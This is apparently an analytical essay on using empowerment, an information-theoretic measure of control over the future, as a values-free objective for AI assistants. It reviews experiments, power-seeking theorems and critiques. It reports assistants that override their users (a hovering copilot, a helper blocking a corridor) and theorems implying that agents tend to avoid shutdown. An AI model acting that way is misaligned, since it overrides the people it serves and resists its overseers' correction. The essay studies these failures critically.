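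Twenty participants played 50 rounds with a copilot trained this way and 50 with one trained without the empowerment term. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the first and 17% with the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also agreed more strongly that the first copilot made parts of the game easier. They rated it 4.7 out of 7 for giving them enough control over the lander, against 3.6 for the other, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions. Participants' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the lander but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters. The study is better evidence that the copilot helped people land than that it gave them more control.

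The copilot also had a goal. Both versions earned a reward for landing at the flags, although they could not see where the flags were, and the empowerment term was added to that reward.

The weight on this addition, c, had to be small. In tests with simulated pilots, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. If c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover in the air. This may be because a lander can end up in many more positions from the air than from the ground, so a copilot trained mainly to increase the spread of these positions gains by staying up. The substitute measure is also based on the positions the lander could reach under random commands, not the player's commands, so a copilot can score well while disregarding the player.

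Jacob Cannell replies in his essay on empowerment that the horizon was too short. This is plausible for a real pilot, because hovering uses up fuel, and a pilot who has landed can refuel, get out or take off again. But the game gives the player nothing to do after landing, so simulating longer trajectories would not by itself make landing attractive. A designer would also have to decide which of the pilot's options outside the lander to include in the model.

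### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) later tested the effect of the horizon directly. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, they trained a helper to increase the "choice" of another agent, the leader. Their main measure, entropic choice, is the entropy of the leader's state n steps ahead, given how the leader normally behaves. They calculated it with the helper's actions held fixed, so that the helper could not raise the entropy by varying its own behaviour.

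Mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A), and entropic choice keeps only the first term. The two are equal if every action has one certain result. With noise, entropic choice also counts variation that the leader does not control, so a wheelchair that veered at random could seem to give the woman more choice. However, the helper can estimate entropic choice by watching, without simulating the leader's possible actions.

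The researchers trained the leader to reach an apple on a grid, then trained the helper with no reward for the apple. In one task, the leader could reach the apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper stood on the switch when trained with a long horizon and enough weight on the future, but did nothing useful with a short horizon and little weight on the future.

In the other task, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader needed no help, but a helper with a short horizon and a high weight on the future blocked the entrance by standing in it. The corridor offered few moves, so the leader's estimated choice stayed high as long as the leader was kept out. With a longer horizon and the same weight on the future, the helper moved out of the way. This gives some support to Cannell's diagnosis, since a longer horizon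 fixed a failure much like the hovering.

By contrast, longer horizons did not reliably help Du and colleagues' method. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested it with horizons from 1 to 12 steps. The helper opened the door only with horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear only with horizons of one or two, so only a horizon of two worked in both tasks. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's substitute for empowerment mixes the helper's own options with the leader's. If so, a longer horizon helps only when the quantity being maximised measures the right agent's options.

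For larger tasks, the helper was trained on immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action, which takes less computation to measure. In a foraging game, two agents could collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. A helper trained on the leader's immediate choice earned the leader about as much reward as a helper trained directly on that reward, and far more than a helper that acted at random. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. When the helpers were trained on immediate choice, the leader was caught less often than with any other kind of helper tested, including those trained on the leader's reward.

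Franzmeyer and colleagues think choice was easier for the helpers to learn from in the tag game because it gave them a score at every step, while the leader's reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader. The result does not make choice a better goal than the leader's real one.

Immediate choice also has a weakness. By definition, it is highest when the leader is equally likely to take any action, which may mean that the leader has many good options or cannot decide. A woman heading straight for a ringing phone would have almost no immediate choice, and an assistant could increase it by making her hesitate.

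### The influence people actually use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, introduced effective empowerment, the measure of actual rather than potential influence that Song and colleagues later applied to language-model agents. The assistant maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ)

where aₜ is the person's action at step t, sₜ is the current state and s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead s⁺ tends to be and the more the later terms in the sum count. Because of the sum, the assistant may accept a low value now to bring the person to a state with more influence later.

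As in EELMA, a neural network estimates the mutual information by comparing real outcomes with unrelated ones. The method doesn't need to simulate the person's possible actions, so it can handle larger problems. According to Myers and colleagues, it outperformed earlier methods on harder versions of the block-moving task and learned to assist in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In their formal setup, the "human" is a second policy that trains alongside the robot.

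They explain effective empowerment as a distance. Each action leads to its own distribution of future states, and they equate mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one. This holds for the best mix of actions, but not for every mix. When the faulty call button was pressed half the time, the mutual information was 0.311 bits, the average of the two distances, while the larger distance was 0.415 bits. The explanation therefore describes the person's potential influence better than the influence the assistant is trained to increase.

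The paper also gives a proof that connects this objective to what people want. With a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the average reward the person achieves. The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. The person tends to choose actions that lead to higher reward, with some randomness.
2. The possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so no state is more likely than another to be what the person wants.
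3. The person can eventually get from the starting state to any other.

The second and third are unrealistic for the woman at home. She is more likely to want a cup of tea than to want to be at a particular spot on the carpet, and a broken hip could permanently prevent her from reaching some states. The guarantee also concerns the average over all possible rewards, so an assistant could meet it and still do badly for a particular person's goals.

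Because effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does, a balcony door that the woman never opens in winter adds nothing to hers during those months, and the assistant has no reason to keep it clear. Myers and colleagues see this focus on behaviour as an advantage, because it directs help towards states the person is likely to want. But it also means that the person's habits partly determine what the assistant helps with, as a list of goals otherwise would.

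### Writing the predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often propose a long block that starts well and then takes a wrong turn, and the programmer has to repair it. The method trains an assistant to write whatever is obvious and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. It prepares the training examples as follows:

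1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely the text after the cut is, given only the text before it. The likelihood falls with each further token, a word or piece of a word.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total likelihood is still above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce exactly that continuation.

For example, suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 30%. The total likelihood is 94% after three tokens and 28% after four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

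The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later text cannot exceed the entropy of that token. If the token is easy to predict, its entropy is low, and so is the programmer's effective empowerment in writing it. The assistant can write it for the programmer, who then reaches the next real decision sooner.

The argument assumes that the language model predicts roughly what the programmer would write, and that the likelihood of the one continuation in the file is a fair estimate of the average uncertainty. The bound shows that predictable text has little effective empowerment, but not that unpredictable text has much. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. The method also never calculates how much influence the programmer has after a suggestion, so it approximates only one part of the objective and relies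 for the rest on the plausible idea that people gain from reaching their decisions sooner.

Predictability also depends on habit. If someone nearly always answers "yes" when a program asks for confirmation, an assistant trained this way would learn to fill in the "yes". The person's effective empowerment at that moment is low because their answer is easy to predict. Their empowerment by the original measure could still be high, because answering "no" would change what happens next.

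The researchers first tested the method with a language model in the programmer's role. Google's Gemma 3 wrote the "human" programs for the 4,138 training problems. With Gemma as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of 554 new problems, compared with 7.0% for the best comparison assistant.

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant. Its detailed results cover six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer. Across these, the improvement over an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens ranges from 31% to 191% and averages about 107%. The comparisons leave out the simulated programmer working alone, so they show which assistant was better but not how much any assistant helped.

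Eighteen people then solved programming problems with two assistants, without knowing which was which. One had the new training. The other was the same model without it, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The results were:

| | Trained to empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
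| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The preference for the new assistant is unlikely to be due to chance, although participants did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and the study cannot show how much of the preference comes from that alone. In the simulated tests, short suggestions alone were not enough, because an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens solved fewer problems even where the programmer accepted more of its suggestions.

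Human preferences also influenced the threshold. In the simulations, a continuation had to be about 80% likely, but the researchers lowered this to about 6% for the human study because participants in a pilot tended to prefer that version. Although the training needs no feedback on individual suggestions, these preferences helped determine how much text the assistant should write. All the tests used short competition-style problems, and the researchers leave ordinary software work to future studies.

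### Where the person's actions came from

In each of these studies, the researchers or their software fixed in advance which variables counted as the person's actions. In the block-moving task, Du and colleagues told the assistant that the person could step into any free neighbouring space. In Lunar Lander, the player's actions were six combinations of thruster settings, which reached the copilot through the game's controls. Myers and colleagues say that the only structural assumption their approach requires is a notion of the human's actions. In the code editor, the person's actions were typing, accepting a suggestion, rejecting it or finishing, and the software kept typed text separate from suggested text.

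Franzmeyer and colleagues come closest to doing without such a list, because their helper in the grid tasks learned from observed changes of state. But those observations already gave the leader's position separately from the helper's. In the foraging and tag games, the researchers calculated the helper's score directly from the leader's policy, which specifies the probability of each of the leader's actions.

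Games and editors make this easy because they receive each participant's input separately. A household robot would have to find the woman and her actions in its camera images. Salge and Polani acknowledge that identifying a person, their possible actions and what they perceive "is not a trivial problem". They expect their principle to work in many situations once a designer supplies a reliable way to detect people and a simplified model of what people can sense and do.

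## Whether control over the future can stand in for values

A robot that opens a heavy door for the woman in the wheelchair doesn't know whether she wants to go to the kitchen. Opening it is still a sensible guess, because access to the kitchen would help with many things she might want and get in the way of very few. The case for using empowerment in place of values extends this guess to everything an assistant does:

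1. Most long-term goals are easier to reach with more options.
2. The woman has some long-term goals, whatever they are.
3. An assistant that gives her more options therefore probably serves her goals, even if it never learns them.

Researchers call the first step instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Steve Omohundro applied it to AI in his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*, and researchers usually use it to warn that AI systems will seek power for themselves. The assistant proposal applies the same reasoning to what an AI should give people.

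Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help agents reach their goals from the claim that they will pursue it. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The case for the assistant needs only the weaker claim, that more options would help the woman, so most of his critique doesn't apply to it. But a robot that robbed a bank on her behalf would also give her more options, and it would have to know her values to know that she would refuse options gained that way.

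### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the first step into mathematics. Their model has a finite number of states, a reward for each state, and an agent that always follows the best policy for its rewards. The discount factor γ again sets how much the future counts, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1. They define the power of a state s as

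POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from s onwards, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In their main example, an agent can shut down for good or enter one of two rooms, with no way back. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay. The left-hand room also has two places, but the agent can stay in only one. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, a very patient agent has a power of 0.50 when shut down, 0.58 in the left-hand room and 0.67 in the right-hand room.

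Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that did not depend on random rewards. Take any reward function that makes the left-hand room better, and swap the rewards of matching places in the two rooms. Now the right-hand room is better. Each exception has a partner that fits the rule, so at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour the right-hand room as favour the left. The theorems mean no more than this by "most" reward functions. Their conditions are:

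1. A state has at least as much power as another, for most reward functions and any γ, if the options it offers contain a copy of the other state's useful options. An option is the pattern of visits to states that a policy produces, and it is useful if some rewards make it the single best one. To make a copy, one swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone.
2. An action is at least as likely to be optimal as an alternative, for most reward functions and any γ, if the options after it contain a copy of the options after the alternative. In addition, the agent must have no other way of reaching the states that lie beyond the two actions.
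3. If only the average reward in the long run matters (γ = 1), the theorem compares the places and loops where the agent can end up. Ending up in the larger of two sets is optimal for most reward functions if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and if neither shares states with any other useful place to end up.

The last theorem implies that a patient agent tends not to stay in any one state forever. Shutdown is usually a state with no exit, so such an agent tends to avoid it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that at least three-quarters of reward arrangements in a small example favour avoiding shutdown, up from an earlier bound of at least a half.

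How much this supports the assistant depends on how the woman's options compare. If opening the door adds the kitchen and takes nothing away, no theorem is needed to show that she can do at least as well as before, whatever her goal, provided the extra choice does her no harm.

Moving her from a home with two pleasant rooms to a different one with three is less certain to help. The new home contains only a copy of her old options, so the theorems' conclusion holds for at least half of the ways to distribute her preferences over the rooms. Her actual preferences are only one of the possible distributions, and they may favour the old home. Thorstad objects more generally that agents act on the values they have, and that rearranged versions of those values are weak evidence of what they will do.

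When someone chooses between a flat near her daughter and one in the city centre, neither flat's set of options contains a copy of the other's, but empowerment still gives each flat a number. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), many choices are like this, and instrumental convergence predicts nothing about them. It predicts more when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, which a household robot will rarely be able to offer.

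The theorems also concern POWER, which can differ from empowerment. Suppose, adapting an example from Turner and colleagues, that the woman picks one of two lunches and later watches one of two films. In one version her lunch determines the film, and in another she chooses each separately. Empowerment is one bit in both versions, whether it is calculated for lunchtime or for the evening, because she can bring about two outcomes each time. If she cares about both the lunch and the film, she is better off choosing separately, and POWER reflects this. Turner and colleagues suggest that empowerment could too, if it measured the whole series of states.

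The move that leads to more power is also not always the better one. In another of their examples, where rewards are random, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often.

### Cannell's stronger claim

In the discussion after *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell says that maximising a person's empowerment today is identical to pursuing that person's long-term values today. He states this as a limit. Suppose V(wₜ) is how much a person values the state of the world at time t, and the person wants to maximise Σ γᵗ V(wₜ). Cannell claims that there is a measure of power P such that, as γ approaches 1, the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ P(wₜ) approaches the plan that maximises Σ γᵗ V(wₜ). He expects this to hold for a wide class of values.

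The claim therefore requires a discount rate close to zero, that is, a γ close to 1. Suppose an hour of physiotherapy reduces the woman's enjoyment today by one unit and increases it by a tenth of a unit every month from next month on. The benefit is worth 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) units to her today. If her monthly γ is 0.99, the benefit is worth 9.9 units and she does the exercises. If it is 0.8, the benefit is worth 0.4 units and she would rather watch television. An assistant that maximised her long-term empowerment would favour the exercises in either case.

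Cannell accepts that people are not perfectly patient, partly because they die. He expects their discount rates to fall as they get better at foreseeing and steering the future, and to fall further if they can one day upload their minds and live indefinitely. But a woman of 85 still has good reason to care more about this year than about the 2060s.

Even for a perfectly patient person, the claim goes beyond what Turner and colleagues proved. Their patient agent collects options on the way to the state it likes best, then stays there. If the woman's favourite place is her armchair, her best plan ends in the armchair, while a plan that maximises her power ends wherever she has the most options. The two plans may well begin the same way. Cannell himself expects the plans of selfish and altruistic AI systems to look alike at first and diverge later, and the same should apply to plans that serve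 a person's goals and plans that maximise that person's empowerment.

### Options that people want to use up

Suppose the woman has a voucher for any one of 16 books. It gives her four bits of choice until she picks a book, and none afterward. An assistant that recalculated her empowerment every evening would always favor keeping the voucher. Charlie Steiner raises this objection in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, arguing that an AI whose only goal is for him to be powerful would oppose his doing anything that uses up power.

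Cannell replies that most spending converts one kind of power into another. Dinner with friends turns money into social standing, and a deep-sea submarine trip turns it into knowledge and a good story. He allows that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real exception. He suggests that an assistant could also adopt the person's own discount rate, though doing so too thoroughly would undo the convergence his argument depends on. Another commenter adds that no horizon is obviously right, since a short one makes the assistant short-sighted and a long one makes it hoard. The conversion reply is partly right, but it works only if the designer has included knowledge and friendship among the outcomes, which the designer would do because people value them.

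Some people want fewer options. The same commenter mentions environmentalists who have themselves tied to a tree, and cites the copilot that hovered instead of letting the player land. A woman who is giving up smoking may want no cigarettes in the house, even though having them would give her more options. The commenter considers an assistant that switches to inferring a person's goal once the person seems ready to commit to something. Such an assistant would need goal inference, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary, and would still have to recognise when someone is making a commitment.

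The hardest case is a person who wants to die. The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if she decided to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell answers that an AI maximising only her empowerment would never favour her death, and he thinks this is the right result. He imagines Bob, who is content until a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Cannell argues that Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and that even now he would probably accept a cure.

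The argument is convincing about Bob, but it relies on what he used to want and what he would choose without the tumour, neither of which is a fact about his empowerment. If the woman is dying and declines a last round of treatment, her earlier wishes may support her decision. The formula cannot distinguish her from Bob, because death reduces empowerment to zero in both cases.

### Fun and pain

Cannell holds that curiosity, social status and even fun derive from empowerment. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that this claim could mean two things. People might be born wanting empowerment and learn that fun and status lead to it. Or evolution might have given people a direct desire for fun and status, because ancestors with that desire gained more control over their surroundings and left more descendants. Byrnes rejects the first account and accepts the second, since children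 and animals play long before they could know that play is useful. People therefore want to have fun and to avoid suffering as ends in themselves, and an AI that wanted only to empower them would want something different from what they want for themselves.

Cannell agrees that the evolutionary account is mostly right. He adds that many popular video games are fun because they give players a growing sense of control. Fun and empowerment therefore overlap, but only partly. Suppose two dressings heal a burn equally quickly and leave the woman equally able to use her hand, but one of them hurts. Both leave her equally empowered, so the assistant has no reason to choose the painless one.

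Cannell's remedy is to use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which he says is why his title includes the word "almost". He expects short-term values to be much easier to learn. That may be true, and the combination is more plausible than empowerment alone. Byrnes's further worry about the long term is that the values least connected to empowerment are the ones that determine what people would do with that power once they had it.

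### Ten lamps and eight careers

Suppose an assistant that maximizes a young man's empowerment can either install ten lamps in his room, each with its own switch, or help him qualify for any one of eight careers. The lamps can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of on and off, which give him 10 bits of empowerment if he can see all the lamps. The careers give him log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the assistant installs the lamps.

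Nobody told the assistant that lamps matter more than careers. The result follows from three decisions that look technical.

**The score depends on which outcomes count as different.** If only the number of lit lamps counts, there are 11 outcomes and the lamps are worth 3.46 bits. If the only distinction is whether he has enough light to read, they are worth one bit. If each career could lead to any of 500 recognisably different working lives, the careers are worth log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits. The designer can make either gift score higher by describing its outcomes in more detail.

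Lengthening the horizon doesn't correct the comparison. With a horizon of one minute, the careers don't count, because he can't qualify as a doctor in that time. With a horizon of thirty years, the careers count, but so do the lamps, because he can still set them in the last minute.

When every action has one certain result, the empowerment formula counts each distinguishable outcome once and gives them all equal weight. If a person can already light the lamps in a house in 516 patterns, a 517th adds as much as the option of a career in medicine would. A switch that set fire to the house would also count, as long as the person could tell the result from the others.

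POWER does not avoid the problem. If rewards are independent and random, a patient agent that can settle in any of n states has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which is 0.999 for the lamps and 0.889 for the careers. But nobody's preferences over lamp patterns are independent and random. If the young man doesn't care which lamps are on, every pattern has the same reward, and choosing among 1,024 of them is worth 0.5, the same as having no choice. The assistant can't tell that this is the case without knowing something about what he values.

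Thorstad uses a similar case against the power-seeking theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but never leave, and where it does only something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If we accept this, we can easily keep AI systems out of trouble by building a Dreamland for them. If we object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too. The same dilemma arises in the lamp example for an assistant that counts outcomes.

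Cannell defends equal weight on the grounds that people's values change unpredictably, so errors in any model of them grow with time. He argues that a forecast of someone's distant values should therefore spread its probability as evenly as possible, and that maximising empowerment is the right policy for such a forecast. But "evenly" is hard to define without first deciding what to spread the probability over, and that choice determines whether the forecast favours, say, lamps or careers. The uncertainty is also never complete. Even without asking the young man, one can be nearly sure that in thirty years he will care more about his work than about which of his lamps are on.

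Even control that covers the right outcomes may be useless. A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagines an AI that seats a person in front of a box, encrypts whatever the person does, and uses the encrypted signal to determine the fate of the universe. Every action leads to a different future, so the channel capacity is enormous, but the person can't aim for any of them. Scrambling the wiring of the ten lamps has the same effect on a small scale. Each setting of the switches still produces its own pattern, so the total stays at 10 bits. The basic formula does not distinguish between the new wiring, which the young man could work out in a few minutes, and a good encryption scheme, which nobody could work out.

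### Putting the goal back in

One response is to count only options that serve a goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define a version of empowerment that considers only those mixes of action sequences that earn enough reward on average:

max I(Aₜʰ; Sₜ₊ₕ | s) subject to E[Q(s, Aₜʰ)] ≥ Q̄

Q is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in state s, takes a given sequence of h actions and then acts optimally. Q̄ is the lowest average Q the designer will accept. Empowerment under this constraint is calculated by changing one step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. When the algorithm reweights the action sequences, it also favours those with a high Q, and the designer sets how strongly with a parameter μ. A μ of zero gives ordinary empowerment, and a very large μ leaves only the best routes to the goal.

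They tested the idea on grids where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. On a grid of 81 cells, the agent had 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment on average when it ignored the goal. As μ increased, this fell almost to zero, because few action sequences were good enough. On another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel. With μ at 0.03, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it went one cell in and stopped, and at 0.17 it reached the goal. The formula doesn't determine which of these is right, so the designer has to know how much the goal matters.

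The experiments also tested whether having more options helps when goals change. In one, the goal jumped to a random cell after five to eight steps. Over 10,000 simulations, an agent that had taken a longer route with more options did no worse after the jump than one that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, especially as the score counted only what happened after the jump and so left out any disadvantage of taking the longer route.

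Goal-directed empowerment can't be calculated until someone writes down a reward function, so it loses the feature that made empowerment attractive. It also doesn't solve the problem of the lamps. If the lamps don't affect the reward, every lamp pattern satisfies the condition, so the lamps still add 10 bits.

POWER can discount the lamps because it averages over reward functions, and a designer can choose which ones to include and how heavily to weight them. If most of them give every lamp pattern the same reward, the lamps stop mattering. Heitzig and Potham's idea of drawing possible goals from language models is another way to supply the weights. But the weights determine the result. As Turner and colleagues point out, a distribution that rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the most power.

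### What "values-free" can still mean

An assistant can do without a list of the woman's goals, but someone must still judge which outcomes count as different, how far ahead to look and how much weight each outcome gets. These judgements matter least when one set of options contains all of another. Repairing the call button or clearing the passage adds to what the woman can do and takes nothing away, so she is at least as well off however the outcomes are weighted. The exceptions are options she would rather not have, such as the cigarettes, and she can tell the assistant about those. Much household help adds options without removing any, and in those cases empowerment can be almost entirely values-free.

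When helping with one thing means giving up another, as with the two flats or the lamps and the careers, any ranking depends on a view of what is worth having. "Values-free" can then mean only that the view isn't specific to her. It comes from the designer, or from statistics about what people tend to want. This is still somewhat useful, because the robot doesn't have to ask about her plans or record them, and she can change her mind without correcting the robot.

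## Why the formula needs an agent before it can be applied

A robot can repair the woman's call button without assuming anything about what she values, but it must assume which events are her actions. The formula cannot identify those events, because it treats whatever variables it is given as actions that an agent is free to choose.

### Actions with their causes removed

The definition of empowerment removes the link from what an agent senses to what it does. Klyubin and colleagues explain that channel capacity "requires complete control over X", where X is the signal that enters the channel. Their diagram of the result has no arrows leading to an action, and they describe the agent in the caption as having "free will".

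Cutting the link is an intervention, so it doesn't require believing that choices are uncaused. But a modeller can intervene on any variable.

A float on a canal's sluice gate automatically opens the gate when the water is high and shuts it when the water is low. We can calculate the gate's empowerment by treating its position as the action and the reading on a downstream gauge as the observation, then removing the causal arrow from the float to the gate. If the two positions lead to two distinguishable readings, the gate's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. A lock-keeper who worked the gate by hand and watched the gauge would have the same empowerment. By the same method, a curtain moving in a draught has empowerment over the light on the carpet.

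Salge and colleagues consider this breadth a strength. They call empowerment universal because it applies to any system one can describe with probabilities, so researchers can use it to compare organisms with very different bodies. This is useful once someone has picked out the agents, but a positive score is not evidence that something is an agent.

Other versions of the measure have the same problem. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) adopts a version by Capdepuy that lets the agent respond to what it observes. The agent's actions then have causes, but the calculation treats the choice of policy as free, and someone has to supply the set of possible policies. Effective empowerment uses the actions that really occur. The float-operated gate scores zero on this version if the state includes the water level, since the level fixes the gate's position.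 But a gate with a faulty motor that opened and shut it at random would score above zero, while a woman with completely predictable habits would score zero.

Steven Byrnes comes closest to making this objection directly, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that the everyday idea of empowerment is that a person's free will can accomplish whatever it wants, where nothing causes free will itself. Since people's decisions and deepest desires do have causes, the idea makes less sense the better one can model the person. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related difficulty that an agent inside its environment has to reason about itself as just another physical system.

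Byrnes's argument undermines the most natural reason for intervening in one place instead of another, but it doesn't refute the formula, because interventions make sense even if everything has a cause. Suppose the robot can predict that a certain remark will make the woman want tea, and that she will then reach for the kettle switch and start the kettle. The remark, the wish, the reach and the switch's movement form a single causal chain, and the formula works whichever of them a modeller labels as her action.

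The formula also fails to detect some forms of manipulation. In Byrnes's example, Bob gets someone to press a button by deceiving them about what it does. Most people would say the press was really Bob's doing. Yet the victim's empowerment is unchanged, because pressing and not pressing still have different results, and the formula does not account for how the victim came to choose.

Cannell mentions such difficulties in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, but thinks they matter little for AI safety because powerful AI systems will probably have to overcome them anyway. Byrnes doubts that an AI's solution for itself would work for people. An AI built to make paperclips has a simple reason to protect its goal, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. But a person who is still working out what she wants needs to be protected from manipulation while remaining free to change her mind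 on good advice.

### Agents and environments can trade places

The mathematics barely distinguishes an agent from its environment. Abel and colleagues begin with an interface, a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. They define an agent as any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment as any rule that turns that history into probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

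Environments therefore have empowerment too. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for the extent to which an agent's observations can influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. According to Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026), a report of a talk by Abel, his motivation is to find quantities that are as basic to a caterpillar or any other agent as mass and energy are to physics.

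This definition of an agent doesn't mention goals or values, and it excludes some things, such as a gate that has rusted shut. But the working gate qualifies, because the water moves it and it changes the water. The equality that Abel and colleagues prove implies that whenever one side of an interface has both properties, the other side does too, so the canal is as much an agent as the gate. An assistant can't use the definition to decide which side to serve, and nobody can apply it before choosing an interface.

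### The controller and the wheel

The choice of boundary changes the result. Suppose the woman's wheelchair has a controller that sends one of four commands at each step. Two commands turn the steering wheel left and two turn it right. The wheel could also stay still, but no command makes it do so. A sensor reports what the wheel did.

If the agent ends at the controller, its actions are the four commands. Because these have only two distinguishable results, Klyubin and colleagues would group them into two "meta-actions", and the agent's empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the agent ends at the wheel, its actions are the wheel's three motions, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Two possible changes to the original chair affect these figures differently:

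| | Agent ends at the controller | Agent ends at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Original chair | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| One command remapped to "stay" | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Wheel given a fourth motion that no command produces | 1 bit | 2 bits |

An assistant with time for only one change would remap the command if its designer had put the boundary at the controller, but would modify the wheel if the designer had put the boundary there. The chair, the sensor and the horizon are the same in both cases.

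Modifying the wheel looks like a mistake, since the woman could never use the new motion. People know this because they know she steers by giving commands, a fact the formula doesn't contain. The controller may not be the right boundary for the agent either. If the woman's stiff fingers can't press the button for the remapped command, the change adds nothing to the empowerment of an agent that ends at her fingertips. One could move the boundary further inwards, to her muscles or nerves, and would still have to ask whether it was the right one.

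The boundary also determines which sensors belong to the agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) that an agent whose calculation includes only location sensors seeks states that give it the most influence over its future location.

### Could empowerment choose its own boundary?

We can't avoid choosing an agent by calculating every candidate's empowerment and picking the highest, because, under a condition given below, adding freely set variables to an agent's actions never lowers its empowerment. The following proof is a reconstruction from the 2005 definition and a standard rule of information theory, not a theorem from the empowerment papers. It covers one time step from a fixed state.

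Let A be the smaller agent's action, S the outcome, and B a variable in its environment, such as the setting of a lamp switch. Let q(b|a) be the probability that B takes the value b after action a if nobody interferes with it. The proof requires that setting B to b has the same effect on the outcome as B taking that value by itself.

1. Choose the mix of actions p*(a) that gives the smaller agent its full capacity, C.
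2. Move B inside the agent boundary. The larger agent can now use any mix p(a, b), including p*(a) q(b|a), which sets B exactly as B would have behaved anyway.
3. Under that mix, A and S have the same joint probabilities as before, so I(A; S) = C.
4. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(A, B; S) = I(A; S) + I(B; S|A). The last term cannot be negative.
5. This mix therefore carries at least C bits, and the larger agent's best mix carries at least as many.

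The larger agent can always imitate the smaller one, and it may do better. For example, the woman can reach eight places in the living room, which gives her 3 bits. If a designer adds the lamp switch to her actions and the state of the lamp to the outcome, she has 16 combinations, or 4 bits. The calculation gives 4 bits even if only her daughter can reach the switch. If the daughter can also choose among eight places in another room, adding those choices raises the total to 7 bits.

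The outcome also grew in this example. By the same chain rule, adding variables to the outcome never lowers empowerment either. Abel and colleagues prove a related result about time, that the influence of a long run of actions is the sum of the influence of its parts.

Simple maximisation therefore favours enlarging the agent until it includes everything that affects the outcome, which leaves an assistant with no environment to improve. If the outcome is fixed, a designer could also count the sensor reading itself as an action, which immediately gives the agent the highest score that the sensor allows.

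Without the condition on B, a larger agent can have less empowerment. Suppose a loose cable reverses the wheelchair's steering at random half the time, and a corrector senses each reversal and undoes it. The woman can choose between left and right, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If someone counts the corrector's output as one of her freely set actions, the definition removes the link that lets the corrector respond to the cable. The chair then turns left half the time whatever she and the corrector do, so her empowerment is zero.

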